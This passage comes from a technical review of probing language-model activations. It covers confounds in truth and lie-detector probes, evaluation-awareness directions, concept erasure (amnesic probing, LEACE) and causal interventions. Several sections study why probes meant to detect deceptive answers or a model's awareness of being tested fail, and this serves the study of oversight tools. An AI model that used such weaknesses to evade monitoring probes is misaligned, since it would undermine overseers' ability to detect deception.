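Most of the earlier probes appear to work on the original prompts. Three of them fall below chance when both answers follow the persona prompt, and all but one fall below chance when compliance is reversed. The exception is the probe made from "Are you being deceptive?", but its score of 0.956 with compliance reversed doesn't count as a success because it ranks answers backwards on the original prompts.

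An AUROC of 0.032, far below chance, means that the probe almost always ranks the obedient falsehood above the disobedient truth, so it is very reliably detecting something other than truth. Likelihood cannot be the explanation for the probe trained on facts in a chat or the "Did you lie?" probe, because both scored 1.000 when likelihood was reversed.

The failures could be due to unnatural text, since a model playing a flat-earther would not normally write the true answer. To check this, the researchers put both answers after the assistant prompt, where the false answer is the unnatural one. The "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.991 there, compared with 0.328 after the persona prompt, so unnatural text alone doesn't explain the drop.

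The confound a probe picks up also depends on the model. The probe trained on true and false replies to one prompt scored 0.032 on the compliance test with Llama but 0.989 with Gemma 3. A dataset that avoids a confound in one model may not avoid it in another, so researchers have to repeat these tests for each model they probe.

### Statements that are neither true nor false

If a dataset contains only true and false statements, a further confound can go unnoticed: "true" may coincide with "supported by what the model has learned", and "false" with everything else. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, added a third class of statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." No model can have learned whether these are true. The datasets cover cities, medicines and word meanings, and the experiments used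 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion weights.

Three ordinary truth probes were given a way to abstain. A method called conformal prediction uses held-out examples to turn each score into a set of labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability. Unless this set contained exactly one of "true" and "false", the answer counted as "neither". The probes still often confidently classified the invented statements as true or false. They did the same with words such as "the" and "city", which come before anything in the sentence that could be true or false.

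Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad then built a probe that has separate detectors for true, false and neither, and searches all the tokens of a statement instead of only the last. It was more accurate and transferred better between datasets. The directions it found for "true" and "false" were far from exact opposites, which is evidence against the usual view that a single axis runs from false to true.

Part of the improvement must come from training on the third class, because a standard linear classifier trained on all three classes also did much better than the two-class probes. The third class also introduces a confound, because invented names are unusual strings of letters and a detector for "neither" may respond to unfamiliar names rather than to a lack of evidence. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that these statements need further validation and suggest using facts from after a model's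 training, which could pair familiar names with claims that can't be judged from the training data.

### How much the prompt decides

The wording of the prompts can matter as much as the choice of examples. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) examined probes for evaluation awareness that contrast average activations on prompts announcing a test and on prompts suggesting real use. Noël wrote six framings of each kind and wrapped the same task texts in all 36 combinations. Directions built from the same pair of framings but different task texts had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, compared with 0.3749 for directions built from different pairs. Only 27.3% of the variance in the directions was common to all the framings.

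The usual score for such a direction is the furthest its AUROC gets from 0.5 at any layer. Earlier studies used this score to ask whether larger models are more aware of being tested, and two of them found opposite trends. Noël changed only the framing of real use and, on four Qwen2.5 models, got correlations of +0.94, −0.02 and −0.82 between score and model size. Across all 36 pairs, 21 correlations were positive and 15 negative, and the range included both published results. Four models are very few for a correlation, but Noël also found both positive and negative correlations in two other model families.

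Noël also compared published scores for the four Qwen2.5 models with those of directions that carry no information about testing. The main control starts from the 204 questions behind the published direction. Each contributes a difference between two activation vectors, and the control flips the sign of each difference at random before averaging:

d = (1/n) Σ s_i(a_i − b_i), where each s_i is +1 or −1 at random.

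The first control keeps the questions, the model and the method the same, and removes only the information about which side each vector belonged to. The second control replaces the direction with random numbers that change from layer to layer about as smoothly as real directions do.

The main control gave eight comparisons across two prompt formats. The meaningless directions reached between 70% and 116% of the published scores, and no model's score was more than two standard deviations above the control in both formats. On Noël's own directions, six of seven models scored below the second control, compared with three of seven for the sign-flipping control. Noël gives the second control less weight because its values vary more across distant layers and so have more chances to produce a high maximum.

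Meaningless directions can score this well because the two classes in the test set are very different texts. One consists of artificial multiple-choice questions and the other of real users' requests, and a classifier using only word counts reached an AUROC of 0.993. Almost any direction will separate such texts to some extent, and the score uses the best layer and ignores which class ranks higher. Nguyen and colleagues used the same source of test data, so their baselines of prompt length and special characters missed most of the differences in wording. Their random directions scored close to 0.5, but if that is an average, it is little evidence that individual random directions fail to separate the classes, because those that separate them well are as likely to rank them backwards as forwards.

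More test questions would not solve the problem. Noël estimates that comparing models with a single pair of framings has a reliability of 0.018 on a scale from 0 to 1. Unlimited test questions would raise this only to 0.021, while unlimited framings would raise it to 0.541. But if models really differ as much as published scores suggest, about nine pairs of framings would be enough for a reliability of 0.80. These estimates do not show that models cannot tell tests from real use, and Noël does not claim that they do.

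### Holding out words, topics and templates

If researchers split a dataset at random, the same words, topics and sentence templates end up in both the training and test data. A stricter test puts all examples that share a word, topic or template in the same set. Ray Choudhury and Kalra's filter came close to doing this for words.

*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) trained truthfulness probes on one dataset and tested them on others, using three models with up to about eight billion weights. The probes generally failed on new tasks, although they transferred between some pairs of tasks. When the probes were limited to a few of the numbers in each vector, transfer was better between tasks whose probes used more of the same numbers.

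*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on bare statements and tested them on prompts that also asked whether the statement was correct. Probes for arithmetic transferred fairly well, but results for factual probes varied widely from layer to layer. Directions learned with and without the question mostly had low cosine similarity, while those learned under differently worded instructions were very similar. A researcher who held out only one wording of the instruction would therefore have concluded that the probe was robust and missed the effect of including an instruction.

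A probe may fail on a held-out group either because it relied on a confound that is absent from that group or because the model encodes the property differently there. Training one probe on both groups helps to separate these causes. If it succeeds on each, a common direction exists, and the original training data were not enough for the probe to find it. Success on a held-out group does not prove that the probe has found the property, because the same confound may be present in every group.

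### Changing the wording

Testing a probe on paraphrases checks whether it depends on the exact wording. Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, made two versions of each of five models, one fine-tuned on correct answers and one on plausible wrong answers. Linear probes told the activations of the two versions apart almost perfectly. On questions from a different benchmark, the probes' AUROCs changed by less than 0.01 for four of the five models. On paraphrases of the original questions, the probes' AUROCs fell to near chance. A study needs to test probes on paraphrases as well as on new topics, because a probe that still works on new topics can fail when the wording changes.

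Zolfaghari also found that fine-tuning leaves a trace in the activations whatever the training data contains. A probe can detect this trace with an AUROC of about 0.99 or more from the first layer, so anyone who compares two fine-tuned models should check whether the probe is detecting the trace rather than the intended property. Here, the trace was largely, but not entirely, separate from the honesty direction.

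In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025), Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues altered true and false statements with typos, negation, unusual word order and translation, then trained new probes on the altered text. The lower the probability the model gave the altered statements, the less well the new probes separated true from false. For Llama 3.1 8B, this was so even on questions the model could answer correctly. A probe trained on the original text may fail on altered text because of its training data, but if a new probe also fails, the more likely explanation is that the model's vectors no longer separate true from false in a form that kind of probe can detect. Haller and colleagues infer that models store knowledge in a fragile way, though bad typos and translation errors can also make a statement harder for any reader to understand.

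### Reversing the confound

Once researchers suspect a particular confound, they can build a test set in which it no longer goes with the property. A probe that reads only the confound scores 0.5 if the two are unrelated in the test set, and close to zero if their relationship is reversed. Reversal is more informative for a probe that reads a mixture of both, because it shows which one determines the probe's answer when they conflict.

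The same examples can repair a probe. The new probe in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* uses facts in a chat, like one of the earlier probes, plus questions with an instruction to give the wrong answer, such as "No matter the question, always answer with No" before a question whose true answer is yes. The researchers included both answers and labelled each by whether it was correct, so in these examples the true answer was less likely and went against the instruction. This raised the AUROC on the compliance test from 0.105 to 1.000.

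That improvement is expected, since the training data reversed the same confound as the test. The rise from 0.885 to 0.976 on answers that share a persona prompt is better evidence, because the new probe's training data contained no personas. But true answers are disobedient and unlikely in that test too, so the test is not fully independent. The new probe did worst on fictional personas. On Gemma 3, its AUROC for a wizard from the Harry Potter books was 0.693 with the shared prompt.

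### Covering more kinds of example

Reversal requires knowing the confound in advance. A more general precaution is to train on many kinds of example, so that the probe gains less from a feature that predicts the label in only one of them. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, October 2026) measured when this helps. The study trained probes for three concepts a monitor might look for: high-stakes situations, replies that could harm someone, and replies that follow the user's instruction. Language models wrote the training conversations, and the tests covered four to six kinds of conversation for each concept.

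Probes needed a median of 22 training examples to achieve half of the possible improvement for both high stakes and harm, but 164 for following instructions. Probes trained and tested on a single kind of conversation needed only 7 to 11 examples for any of the three. The difference came mostly from how well a probe trained on one kind worked on the others. A probe for high stakes trained on one kind reached an average AUROC of 0.98 on the rest, compared with 0.86 for harm and 0.80 for instructions. With real conversations, the figures were 0.87, 0.75 and 0.59. Refusing a harmless request and ignoring a newly supplied document are both failures to follow instructions, but training a probe on examples of one does little to help it detect the other.

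A developer can measure this transfer on generated data before seeing any real use. If there are K kinds and the average transfer AUROC is T, Checkervarty estimates that the mixture needs 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T) times as many examples as a single kind. For instructions, with six kinds and T = 0.80, the formula gives 3, but the measured ratio was about 5. The estimate is rough, but it shows whether a few dozen examples might be enough or a few hundred are needed.

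A probe may also transfer well because every kind of example shares the same confound. Checkervarty's test sets guard against one such confound, topic. Three of the four harm sets pair each prompt with a harmful and a harmless reply, so a probe that detects only the topic scores 0.5 on them. The instruction-following sets use the same design.

### Predicting activations from features

Researchers can also measure the property and the confound together. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, turned the probe round, as Ivanova and colleagues had recommended for comparing sets of features. Their encoding probe predicts a model's activations from a list of features by linear regression. Its error is the unexplained variance,

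UV = sum of squared errors / total sum of squares = 1 − R².

They then removed one set of features at a time and fitted the probe again. The rise in UV measures what that set contributes beyond the others. In an invented example, UV is 0.50 with all the features, 0.53 without grammatical ones, 0.60 without word vectors and 0.75 without either. The unique contribution of the grammatical features is therefore 0.03, and that of the word vectors is 0.10. The other 0.12 of the total 0.25 rise comes from information that either set can supply. An ordinary probe for part of speech could score well using only this shared information.

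In BERT, word vectors from fastText contributed more than grammatical features, but removing the grammatical features always raised UV. Shen and colleagues conclude, probably correctly, that BERT encodes syntactic information beyond what the words explain. However, their grammatical features included each word's position and the sentence length. BERT adds a position vector to every token, so part of the measured contribution may come from position rather than grammar. Removing position separately would show whether it does.

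Researchers can also use the encoding probe to compare features whose decoding scores are not comparable. In the speech model wav2vec2, ordinary probes identified the speaker with a balanced accuracy of 94.5% and the speech sound with 70.3%, yet speech sounds contributed more to the activations than the speaker did. After the model was fine-tuned for speaker recognition, ordinary probes could still identify speech sounds from the top layers, although these sounds explained almost none of the variance there. However, the model may still use a feature that contributes little, and Shen and colleagues advise caution in ranking sets of features that are not equally rich. Like conditional probing, the method controls only for features that the researcher includes.

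### Why the list of confounds is never complete

On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored 1.000 for likelihood, 1.000 for persona belief and 0.990 for compliance. A researcher who ran only these three tests would have accepted the probe. But when true and false answers followed the same persona prompt, its AUROC was 0.171. Some other confound must be affecting the probe, but *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* does not identify it. The researchers expect that there are many more, and that one of them may make their own probe fail.

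Some confounds are hard to reverse because they come from the labelling itself. GPT-4o labelled Checkervarty's high-stakes test sets, so on those sets a probe for high stakes can do no better than a probe for whatever GPT-4o would call high stakes. To tell the two probes apart, researchers would need conversations that people have labelled independently, including some on which they disagree with GPT-4o. More examples labelled by GPT-4o would not help.

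## Does the model use what the probe reads?

A probe can avoid every known confound and still detect information that the model does not use. To test whether a property meets Harding's criterion of use, researchers have trained models on tasks that do not require the property, and have altered the activations of already trained models to see whether the output changes.

### Models with no need for the property

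Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. MultiNLI, the usual training set for this task, has 392,702 sentence pairs. The researchers kept only the 69,652 in which both main verbs are in the past tense. Tense never varies in this control dataset, so it cannot help a network choose an answer. One of two other control datasets had only singular subjects, and the other had only singular objects. For comparison, the researchers also trained the same networks on random samples of MultiNLI of equal size. Unlike a control task, which changes only the probe's labels, a control dataset changes the model's training data.

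The researchers then probed each network's sentence vectors for the property, using new sentences in which it did vary. The words that reveal the answer in the test sentences never occurred in the probe's training sentences, so the probe could not have memorised them. The table gives percentage accuracies for a network that runs LSTMs over the sentence in both directions and averages their vectors. Guessing would score 50%.

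| Property | Pretrained word vectors: property varied | Pretrained word vectors: property constant | Random word vectors: property varied | Random word vectors: property constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 | 63.8 | 63.1 |
| Number of the subject | 79.5 | 78.8 | 68.5 | 69.1 |
| Number of the object | 76.1 | 75.5 | 63.9 | 63.8 |

Holding the property constant changed the probe's accuracy by less than one point in every row. Much of that accuracy came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. When the networks started from random word vectors instead, accuracy fell by about 10 to 20 points, but it stayed well above 50% whether or not the property had varied.

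In a simpler test, a network had to judge whether two strings of the letters a and b began with the same letter. Ravichander and colleagues inserted a c at a random place in a random half of the strings, and probes could tell which strings contained a c far more often than chance. This is the planted property that Ivanova and colleagues cite. When Ravichander and colleagues made the network's vectors smaller, the probes did worse but the network did its task equally well, which suggests that larger networks keep useless information because they have room for it.

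These experiments show that a probe can decode a property that was not useful in training, but the networks' outputs might still depend on that property. Training a network only on past-tense sentences doesn't teach it to ignore tense, so its output might change on present-tense sentences. Researchers also can't apply the method to a general language model, because nobody can collect ordinary text in which part of speech never varies. For such models, they have to intervene on the activations.

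### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed a property from BERT's vectors and then measured how well the model predicted words. To remove the property, they trained a linear probe for it and projected the probe's direction out of every vector.

In two dimensions, suppose that a probe has the weights w = (1, 1) and predicts "verb" when w·h is positive and "noun" when it is negative. The vector h = (3, 1) scores 4, so the probe predicts "verb". The projection subtracts the part of h that lies along w:

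h′ = h − (w·h / w·w) w = (3, 1) − (4/2)(1, 1) = (1, −1).

The new vector scores 1 − 1 = 0. The vector (−1, −3), which scored −4 and counted as a noun, also moves to (1, −1), so the probe can no longer distinguish the two.

BERT's vectors have 768 numbers, and other directions may still encode the property. The researchers trained a new probe on the projected vectors, removed its directions, and repeated this until a new probe did at most one percentage point better than always guessing the most common label. This procedure is called iterative nullspace projection. Removing coarse part of speech, which has 12 classes, took 20 probes and therefore 240 directions, because each probe has one direction per class.

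Removing 240 directions might harm any model, whatever information those directions contain, so Elazar and colleagues removed the same number of random directions as a control. The table gives percentages for BERT's last layer when the word to be predicted is hidden, as it was in BERT's training.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Words predicted: before | Words predicted: random directions removed | Words predicted: property removed |
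|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 71.2 | 820 | 57.0 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Part of speech, detailed | 78.3 | 675 | 57.0 | 24.7 | 6.0 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 84.4 | 240 | 57.0 | 54.6 | 33.3 |
| Type of name | 90.7 | 95 | 57.7 | 56.9 | 48.4 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.5 | 35 | 57.7 | 57.5 | 56.9 |
| End of a phrase | 83.2 | 52 | 57.7 | 57.3 | 56.2 |

The row for coarse parts of speech gives the clearest evidence that the model uses the property, because removing it lowered performance by 24 points, while removing random directions lowered it by only two. The row for grammatical relations is uninformative because the procedure removed 820 directions from vectors with 768 numbers, which left no information for BERT to use, and the random control did the same.

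Probe accuracy predicted these effects poorly. A probe for the start of a phrase was 26 points more accurate than guessing the more common label, yet removing that property lowered BERT's accuracy by less than one point. A probe for types of name was only about five points better than guessing, because most words are not names, but removing that property lowered BERT's accuracy by nine points. When BERT could see the word it had to predict, removing phrase boundaries slightly improved its accuracy. Across the six properties in that version, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of removal was 0.085, but six properties are too few to rule out a correlation. The number of directions removed also differed between properties, so Elazar and colleagues decline to rank the properties by importance.

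BERT's mistakes also fit the loss of part-of-speech information. After coarse part-of-speech information was removed, its accuracy fell from 82% to 17% on determiners such as "the" and from 78% to 4% on conjunctions, but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. In the 12,700 cases where the text had a determiner, a conjunction or punctuation, BERT predicted a noun or verb 200 times before the removal and 3,982 times after it. In one sentence it replaced "and" with "rotate". These mistakes are better evidence than the overall drop, since general damage would not obviously make BERT confuse function words with nouns and verbs.

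After the removal, a further control gave BERT the true label as an extra list of numbers and retrained its output step. Accuracy for coarse parts of speech rose to 66.5%, above the original 57.0%, because the original BERT was not given the hidden word's true part of speech. The researchers concluded from the rise that the removal had affected only the property, but the added label could have compensated for the loss of other information.

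### Why erasure can remove the wrong thing

Kumar and colleagues object that flaws in the probe carry over to amnesic probing. They proved that a probe can give weight to a confound even when the property alone is enough for the classification. The projection removes whatever the probe gives weight to, so it can remove the confound as well.

Suppose that in the vector (3, 1) the first number encodes a person's gender and the second the person's profession. A classifier for profession uses only the sign of the second number, so it does not use gender. But gender and profession are correlated in the data, and the probe for gender learns the weights (1, 1) instead of (1, 0). Projecting out the direction (1, 1) turns (3, 1) into (1, −1), which reverses the sign of the second number and changes the classifier's answer. In amnesic probing, this change would count as evidence that the classifier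 used gender. If a second probe then finds the direction (1, −1), projecting that out as well leaves (0, 0), which gives the classifier no information about profession.

The researchers confirmed this on text classifiers built not to use the property in question. Much as Ravichander and colleagues had, they trained the classifiers on data in which the property had only one value. One classifier judged whether a sentence contradicts another, and the researchers tried to erase the presence of negation words such as "never", which go with contradictions in this dataset. Whenever the probe's data contained such a correlation, iterative projection eventually lowered the classifier's accuracy to chance. The accuracy of two tweet classifiers fell below 60%. Stronger correlations made accuracy fall in fewer steps.

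Stopping the erasure earlier did not solve the problem. In an artificial dataset, a classifier detected number words in sentences, and the erasure was meant to remove sentence length. By the time the classifier's accuracy began to fall, changing a sentence's length shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25%, more than before any erasure. The projection had mixed length into the information the classifier used.

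Comparing the result with the removal of random directions does not rule out this error. The comparison shows that the removed directions mattered to the model, but they may have mattered because of the confound. BERT's confusion of function words with nouns and verbs is harder to explain by a confound, although a correlate of part of speech, such as word frequency, could cause some of it.

### Erasing with a single calculation

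Iterative projection also removes far more than it needs to. *LEACE* (2023) derives the smallest change that will do the job, starting from a proof that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess, on any convex loss such as cross-entropy, if and only if the average vector is the same for every class. It is therefore enough to make the averages equal. The formula, which gives the method its name (least-squares concept erasure), is

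r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ).

Here μ is the average of all vectors, and W rescales the space so that the data vary equally in every direction. P picks out the part of the rescaled vector that correlates with the labels, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. Of all linear maps with an added constant that make the class averages equal, this one changes the vectors least on average.

The earlier example of a probe misled by a confound shows the difference. Its positive examples were (1, 1) and (3, −1), its negative examples were (−1, −1) and (−3, 1), and the probe's direction was (1, 1). Projecting that direction out gives (0, 0) and (2, −2) for the positives and (0, 0) and (−2, 2) for the negatives. A new probe can still separate (2, −2) from (−2, 2), so the procedure runs again and leaves only zeros. LEACE instead turns each vector (p, c) into (−c, c). Both classes then consist of (−1, 1) and (1, −1), so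 no probe can tell them apart, but the confound c keeps its value in every example.

LEACE can leave c unchanged here only because c averages zero in both classes. If positive examples had a higher c on average, LEACE would have to change c too to make the averages equal. LEACE changes the vectors less than iterative projection does, but it cannot distinguish a property from its correlates either. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) describes a successor, SPLINCE. It also preserves the correlation between the vectors and the labels of a task the researcher wants to protect, but this helps only with correlates the researcher has thought of.

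LEACE erased 18 coarse parts of speech from BERT by removing 17 dimensions. Twenty rounds of iterative projection removed 360, yet a probe could still do better than always guessing the most common label. The layer where part of speech seemed to matter most also depended on the method. Iterative projection did the most harm at layer 6, while LEACE had only a mild effect until layer 8 and its largest effect at layer 11. Elazar and colleagues, who subtracted the damage done by removing random directions, had also found the largest effect at layer 11 when the word was visible. Linear probes predict part of speech best from earlier layers.

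Because LEACE changes the representations so little, researchers can apply it at every layer of a model in turn, which *LEACE* calls concept scrubbing. The next table gives the resulting loss in bits per byte of text, where lower is better. Spectral attribute removal (SAL) also makes the class averages equal but does not minimise the change. The last column gives the loss of a predictor that uses only token frequencies.

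| Model | No change | Random directions | LEACE | SAL | Token frequency only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

The comparison with random directions supports the claim that language models rely to some extent on linearly encoded part of speech. The paper takes the increase in loss under LEACE as strong evidence that they rely on it heavily, but the size of the effect is hard to interpret. LEACE and SAL both remove all linear information about part of speech, yet SAL raised LLaMA 7B's loss by more than twice as much. After LEACE, Pythia 12B did worse than a predictor that ignores context. Losing part of speech alone could not explain that, because a model that had lost nothing else could still predict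 from how common each token is. The scrubbed vectors probably also disrupted other processing.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* points out that the AUROC after erasure may not be 0.5 even when the positive and negative examples have the same average score. Suppose the positive examples score 3, −1, −1 and −1 and the negative ones all score 0. Both averages are 0, but a positive example outranks a negative one in only a quarter of the pairs, so the AUROC is 0.25.

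### Scoring the interventions themselves

Instead of erasing a property, an intervention can change its value, for example from singular to plural. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) compares erasure with such counterfactual edits on completeness and selectivity. Completeness is how fully the intervention changes the property it targets, and selectivity is how well it leaves other properties alone. This selectivity is unrelated to selectivity on a control task. The study measures both qualities with validation probes trained on different data from the probes that guide the intervention.

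After a perfect edit to plural, the validation probe should give "plural" a probability of 1. After a perfect erasure, it should give every value the same probability. With δ for the total variation distance between the actual and the ideal probabilities, and k for the number of possible values,

completeness of an edit = 1 − δ,

completeness of an erasure = 1 − δ · k/(k − 1).

In an invented example, an edit to plural brings the probe to 90% plural, so the distance is 0.1 and completeness is 0.9. An erasure leaves the probe at 70% singular and 30% plural. The distance from an even split is 0.2 and k is 2, so completeness is 0.6. Selectivity compares a probe for another property before and after the intervention. If either intervention moves that probe's probabilities from 80% and 20% to 60% and 40%, the distance is 0.2. Dividing by 0.8, the largest distance possible from that starting point,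 gives 0.25, so selectivity is 0.75. Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, which is 0.82 for the edit and 0.67 for the erasure. An intervention that does nothing is perfectly selective but has low reliability because it is incomplete.

The experiments used BERT and sentences such as "the boy with the keys … the door", where BERT has to choose between "locks" and "lock". The target was the grammatical number of the subject, "boy", and the property to leave unchanged was the number of the nearer noun, "keys". The two were independent in the data for the validation probes, so information about one would not help a probe predict the other.

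Canby and colleagues found that counterfactual edits were more complete and more reliable than erasure at every layer, and concluded that erasure may not be an effective way to test what a model uses. No method was reliable at every layer. Edits guided by non-linear probes did better than linear methods in early and middle layers but worse in late ones. With every method, more complete interventions were less selective. The more reliable interventions also changed BERT's choice of verb more, which suggests that the scores measure something relevant to the model and not only to the probes.

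That last result matters because the scoring might unfairly favour some edits. The non-linear methods search for a small change that makes one probe predict the new value. Such a change might also alter the prediction of a similar validation probe without altering the information BERT uses. The scoring may also put erasure at a disadvantage, because a validation probe trained on ordinary vectors has to assign equal probability to both values for vectors unlike any in its training data. The study tested one model and two properties with two values each, so it is better evidence for preferring edits on questions like subject–verb agreement than for abandoning erasure in general. An edit is also the more natural experiment for a property such as "this is a test", where the opposite value is well defined, because it yields a prediction about what the model should do next.

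### A truth probe taken apart

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) asked which parts of a successful probe's direction affect the model in *Decodability is Not Causality*. They instructed Gemma-2-9B to answer "True" or "False" incorrectly, and their probe separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98.

They used a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rebuild each activation vector from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions, called features. If dᵢ is the direction of feature i and fᵢ is how active the feature is on a given input, then h ≈ Σ fᵢdᵢ. A linear probe's score is therefore approximately

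w·h ≈ Σ fᵢ(w·dᵢ).

The researchers ranked the dictionary's 16,384 features by how closely they align with the probe, |w·dᵢ|. They also ranked them by gradient, which measures how much a tiny change in a feature's activity would shift the model's preference between "True" and "False". The two top-200 lists shared only 22 features, though chance would give about two.

Next they removed sets of 16 features by subtracting fᵢdᵢ from the vector, and counted how often the model's answer changed.

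| Features removed | Answers changed | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen to reproduce the probe's score, including activity | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Highest gradient | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The most aligned features moved the probe's score three times as much as features high in both rankings, but changed half as many answers. Alignment is a poor guide to which features change answers, partly because it leaves out activity. A feature with an alignment of 0.9 and an activity of 0.1 adds 0.09 to the probe's score, while one with an alignment of 0.3 and an activity of 5 adds 1.5. When Tiwari and colleagues accounted for activity, 16 features changed almost as many answers as removing the probe's entire direction, which changed 18.1%.

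The paper's title is therefore broader than its main result. The probe's direction did influence the model, but the attempt to find the responsible features from the probe's weights alone failed. It is also unclear whether the influence concerns truth. In one run on 800 statements, removing the features high in both rankings changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and four the other way, and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. Removing features that merely favour the word "True" would produce the same pattern. The results come from one layer of one model. When the researchers chose the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the gap between the two groups narrowed, with 12.2% for features high in both rankings and 8.5% for features aligned only with the probe.

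### Influence without decodability, and the reverse

In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained a 12-layer vision transformer to count between one and ten black shapes in an image, which it did without error. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and treats each patch as a token. An additional summary token collects information from the patches, and the model uses this token to produce its answer.

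To test influence, the researchers used activation patching, which copies a vector from one run of the model into another. In the first run, the model saw an image with a square and a rectangle. In the second, it saw an image with only the square. They copied the square's vector from the first run into the same place in the second. In the middle layers, this changed the model's answer from 1 to 2, even though the square looks the same in both images. The square's vector must already have carried some information about the rectangle.

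Linear probes for the count did poorly on these middle-layer vectors. In the final layers, they read the count from the shapes' vectors with over 90% accuracy, but copying those vectors no longer changed the answer. Probes also read the count from the summary token's vector with over 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but copying that vector changed the answer only in the final layers.

The final-layer result is a convincing case of information that the model does not use, because by then the summary token has little left to collect. The evidence that a vector can influence the answer when a probe cannot decode the count from it is weaker. The probes were tested on identifying the exact count out of ten, whereas copying a vector only needed to change the answer from 1 to 2. Copying the rectangle's vector from images with three shapes into a run with the rectangle alone raised the answer to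 2, not 3, so these vectors seem to carry a rough signal of "more than this one". A probe for that signal might have succeeded. The dataset also had only 1,000 images, a quarter reserved for testing, which limits what a probe on 768 numbers can learn.

How well a probe can read a direction can match that direction's influence on the output in one model but not in another. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the two in models trained on both text and images. They subtracted the average vector for images from the average for text, then removed the resulting direction while the models answered text-only questions. In Chameleon-7B, removing it at layer 5 lowered accuracy on spatial navigation by 27.6 points and raised accuracy on logical expressions by 5.6 points. Removing it at layer 20 had almost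 no effect. A probe along the direction performed best at the layer where removal did the most harm.

BAGEL, another model in the study, has separate pathways for understanding and generating images. In the understanding pathway, a probe along the corresponding direction had an accuracy of 0.73, well above that of random directions, but removing the direction did not harm performance on spatial tasks more than on logical ones. In the generation pathway, removal lowered scores on spatial tasks by 16.8 points more than on logical ones. A researcher with only the probe's result would not have known which pathway to intervene on.

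Wang and colleagues made a related comparison over the course of training, in their study of 12 properties in two Pythia models. They took the directions that a probe uses and computed what share of the loss's gradient falls within them. If a probe uses k of a vector's d dimensions, random directions would capture a share of k/d on average, so the measure is

log2(share / (k/d)),

minus the same quantity for a control task. If 16 of 2,048 dimensions capture 3.1% of the gradient instead of the expected 0.8%, the first term is 2. For parts of speech in the larger model, the measure peaked within the first 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and then declined, while the property remained easy to decode. The first peak came before the steepest rise in decodability for 11 of the 12 properties in the smaller model and nine in the larger. Later checkpoints with equal probe scores can therefore differ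 in how sensitive the loss is to what the probe reads. But a gradient measures only the effect of a tiny change, and in Tiwari and colleagues' experiment the features with the highest gradients changed few answers when removed.

### What an intervention leaves open

If removing a direction harms a model more than a suitable control does, the model's output depends on something along that direction, at that layer and for those inputs. The strength of this evidence depends on the control. Elazar and colleagues compared removing the probe's directions with removing the same number of random ones, but the probe's directions may account for more of the variation in the vectors, so removing them may be a larger change. Zhang and colleagues also matched the amount removed. In a test on Chameleon's first eight layers, removing their direction harmed spatial tasks 15.2 points more than logical ones,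 whereas removing the matched directions harmed spatial tasks slightly less than logical ones. They also removed the direction at layer 5 and added it back at layer 6, which recovered 8.0 points. This is partial evidence that the missing information caused the loss.

Even with a good control, the change may put the model in a state that no text would produce. Such states can be misleading, as in Hewitt's steering experiments, where longer vectors produced different tasks instead of more of the same one. Copying a vector from a real run reduces this risk because the vector itself occurs naturally, but it also carries over every other difference between the two inputs. Using pairs of inputs that differ only in the property keeps those differences small.

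An intervention with no effect is harder to interpret, because the model may have the information elsewhere. When Elazar and colleagues removed coarse parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy. The projection removed what a linear probe could read, and the following layers rebuilt it from what was left. Removals in the second half of the network led to losses of 17 to 46 points. In the vision transformer, copying into the summary token in the middle layers had no effect, possibly because the patches kept sending it the correct count.

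Zhang and colleagues also found possible backups. In the model Emu3, removing the direction from either of two separate groups of layers, one early and one late, harmed nearly the same tasks, which suggests that the model has two copies of the information. In BAGEL, they removed the direction from the generation pathway and then amplified 16 directions from the understanding pathway. Accuracy on spatial tasks recovered by 6.9 points, but accuracy on control tasks also rose by 5.1 points, so the second pathway may have improved performance generally rather than provided a backup. To test for a backup, researchers have to remove both sources at once and check whether the harm exceeds the sum of the separate effects.

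A null result can also come from intervening on the wrong direction. In Chameleon-30B, Zhang and colleagues first computed the direction from the model's embedding table and artificial sequences of image tokens. Removing it had no effect in any of 19 combinations of layers and strengths. When they recomputed the direction from real images, removing it harmed spatial tasks 33.2 points more than logical ones. If they had stopped at the first direction, they could have reported that the larger model does not use the information.

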